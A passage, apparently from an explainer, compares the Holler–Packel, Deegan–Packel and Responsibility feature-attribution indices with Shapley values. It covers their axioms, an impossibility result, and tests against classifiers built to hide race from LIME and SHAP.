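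In the loan example, the Holler–Packel index gives every feature a score of 1. The other two indices give age and purpose 1/2 each, and credit score and bank balance 1 each. Those two indices differ on Huang and Marques-Silva's classifier, which returns $x_2$ when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ otherwise. At $(1, 1, 1)$ the sets are $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
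| Holler–Packel | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Deegan–Packel | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Marginal Shapley | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

Each of the three indices is the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms. All three lists include symmetry and a version of the dummy axiom that gives zero to any feature that is in none of the sets. Irrelevant features therefore get no credit, unlike with Shapley values, which Huang and Marques-Silva criticised for this. The lists differ in their monotonicity axioms and in what they require of the total. For the Holler–Packel index, the required total is the sum of the counts, so that axiom already assumes much of the result.

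Biradar and colleagues also prove that some axioms are incompatible. Attributions can't always sum to 1 if each feature's attribution depends only on the sets that contain it. If a high credit score is the only way to get a loan, credit score must get an attribution of 1. Adding bank balance as an alternative doesn't change the sets that contain credit score, so credit score's attribution stays at 1. By the same reasoning, bank balance must also get 1, which makes the total 2.

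The user can conclude that any feature with a positive score belongs to some minimal set that guarantees the decision, but not that changing the feature would alter the decision. The applicant's credit score has the highest possible Responsibility index, but the bank would still approve the loan if the credit score fell to 650.

Biradar and colleagues tested the indices on classifiers built to deceive LIME and SHAP. These classifiers used a sensitive feature for realistic inputs and harmless features for the unrealistic inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. On criminal-justice records, SHAP ranked race first for 41.6% of people, while the two counting indices did for 86.7% and the Responsibility index for 94.6%. In the version built to deceive LIME, LIME never ranked race first, but the three indices did for at least 84% of people.

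However, the Responsibility index often produces ties. In the test against SHAP, it also ranked each of the two harmless features first for about 61% of people. All three indices also take a lot of computation because they require finding every minimal set, and finding even one is intractable for most common kinds of model.
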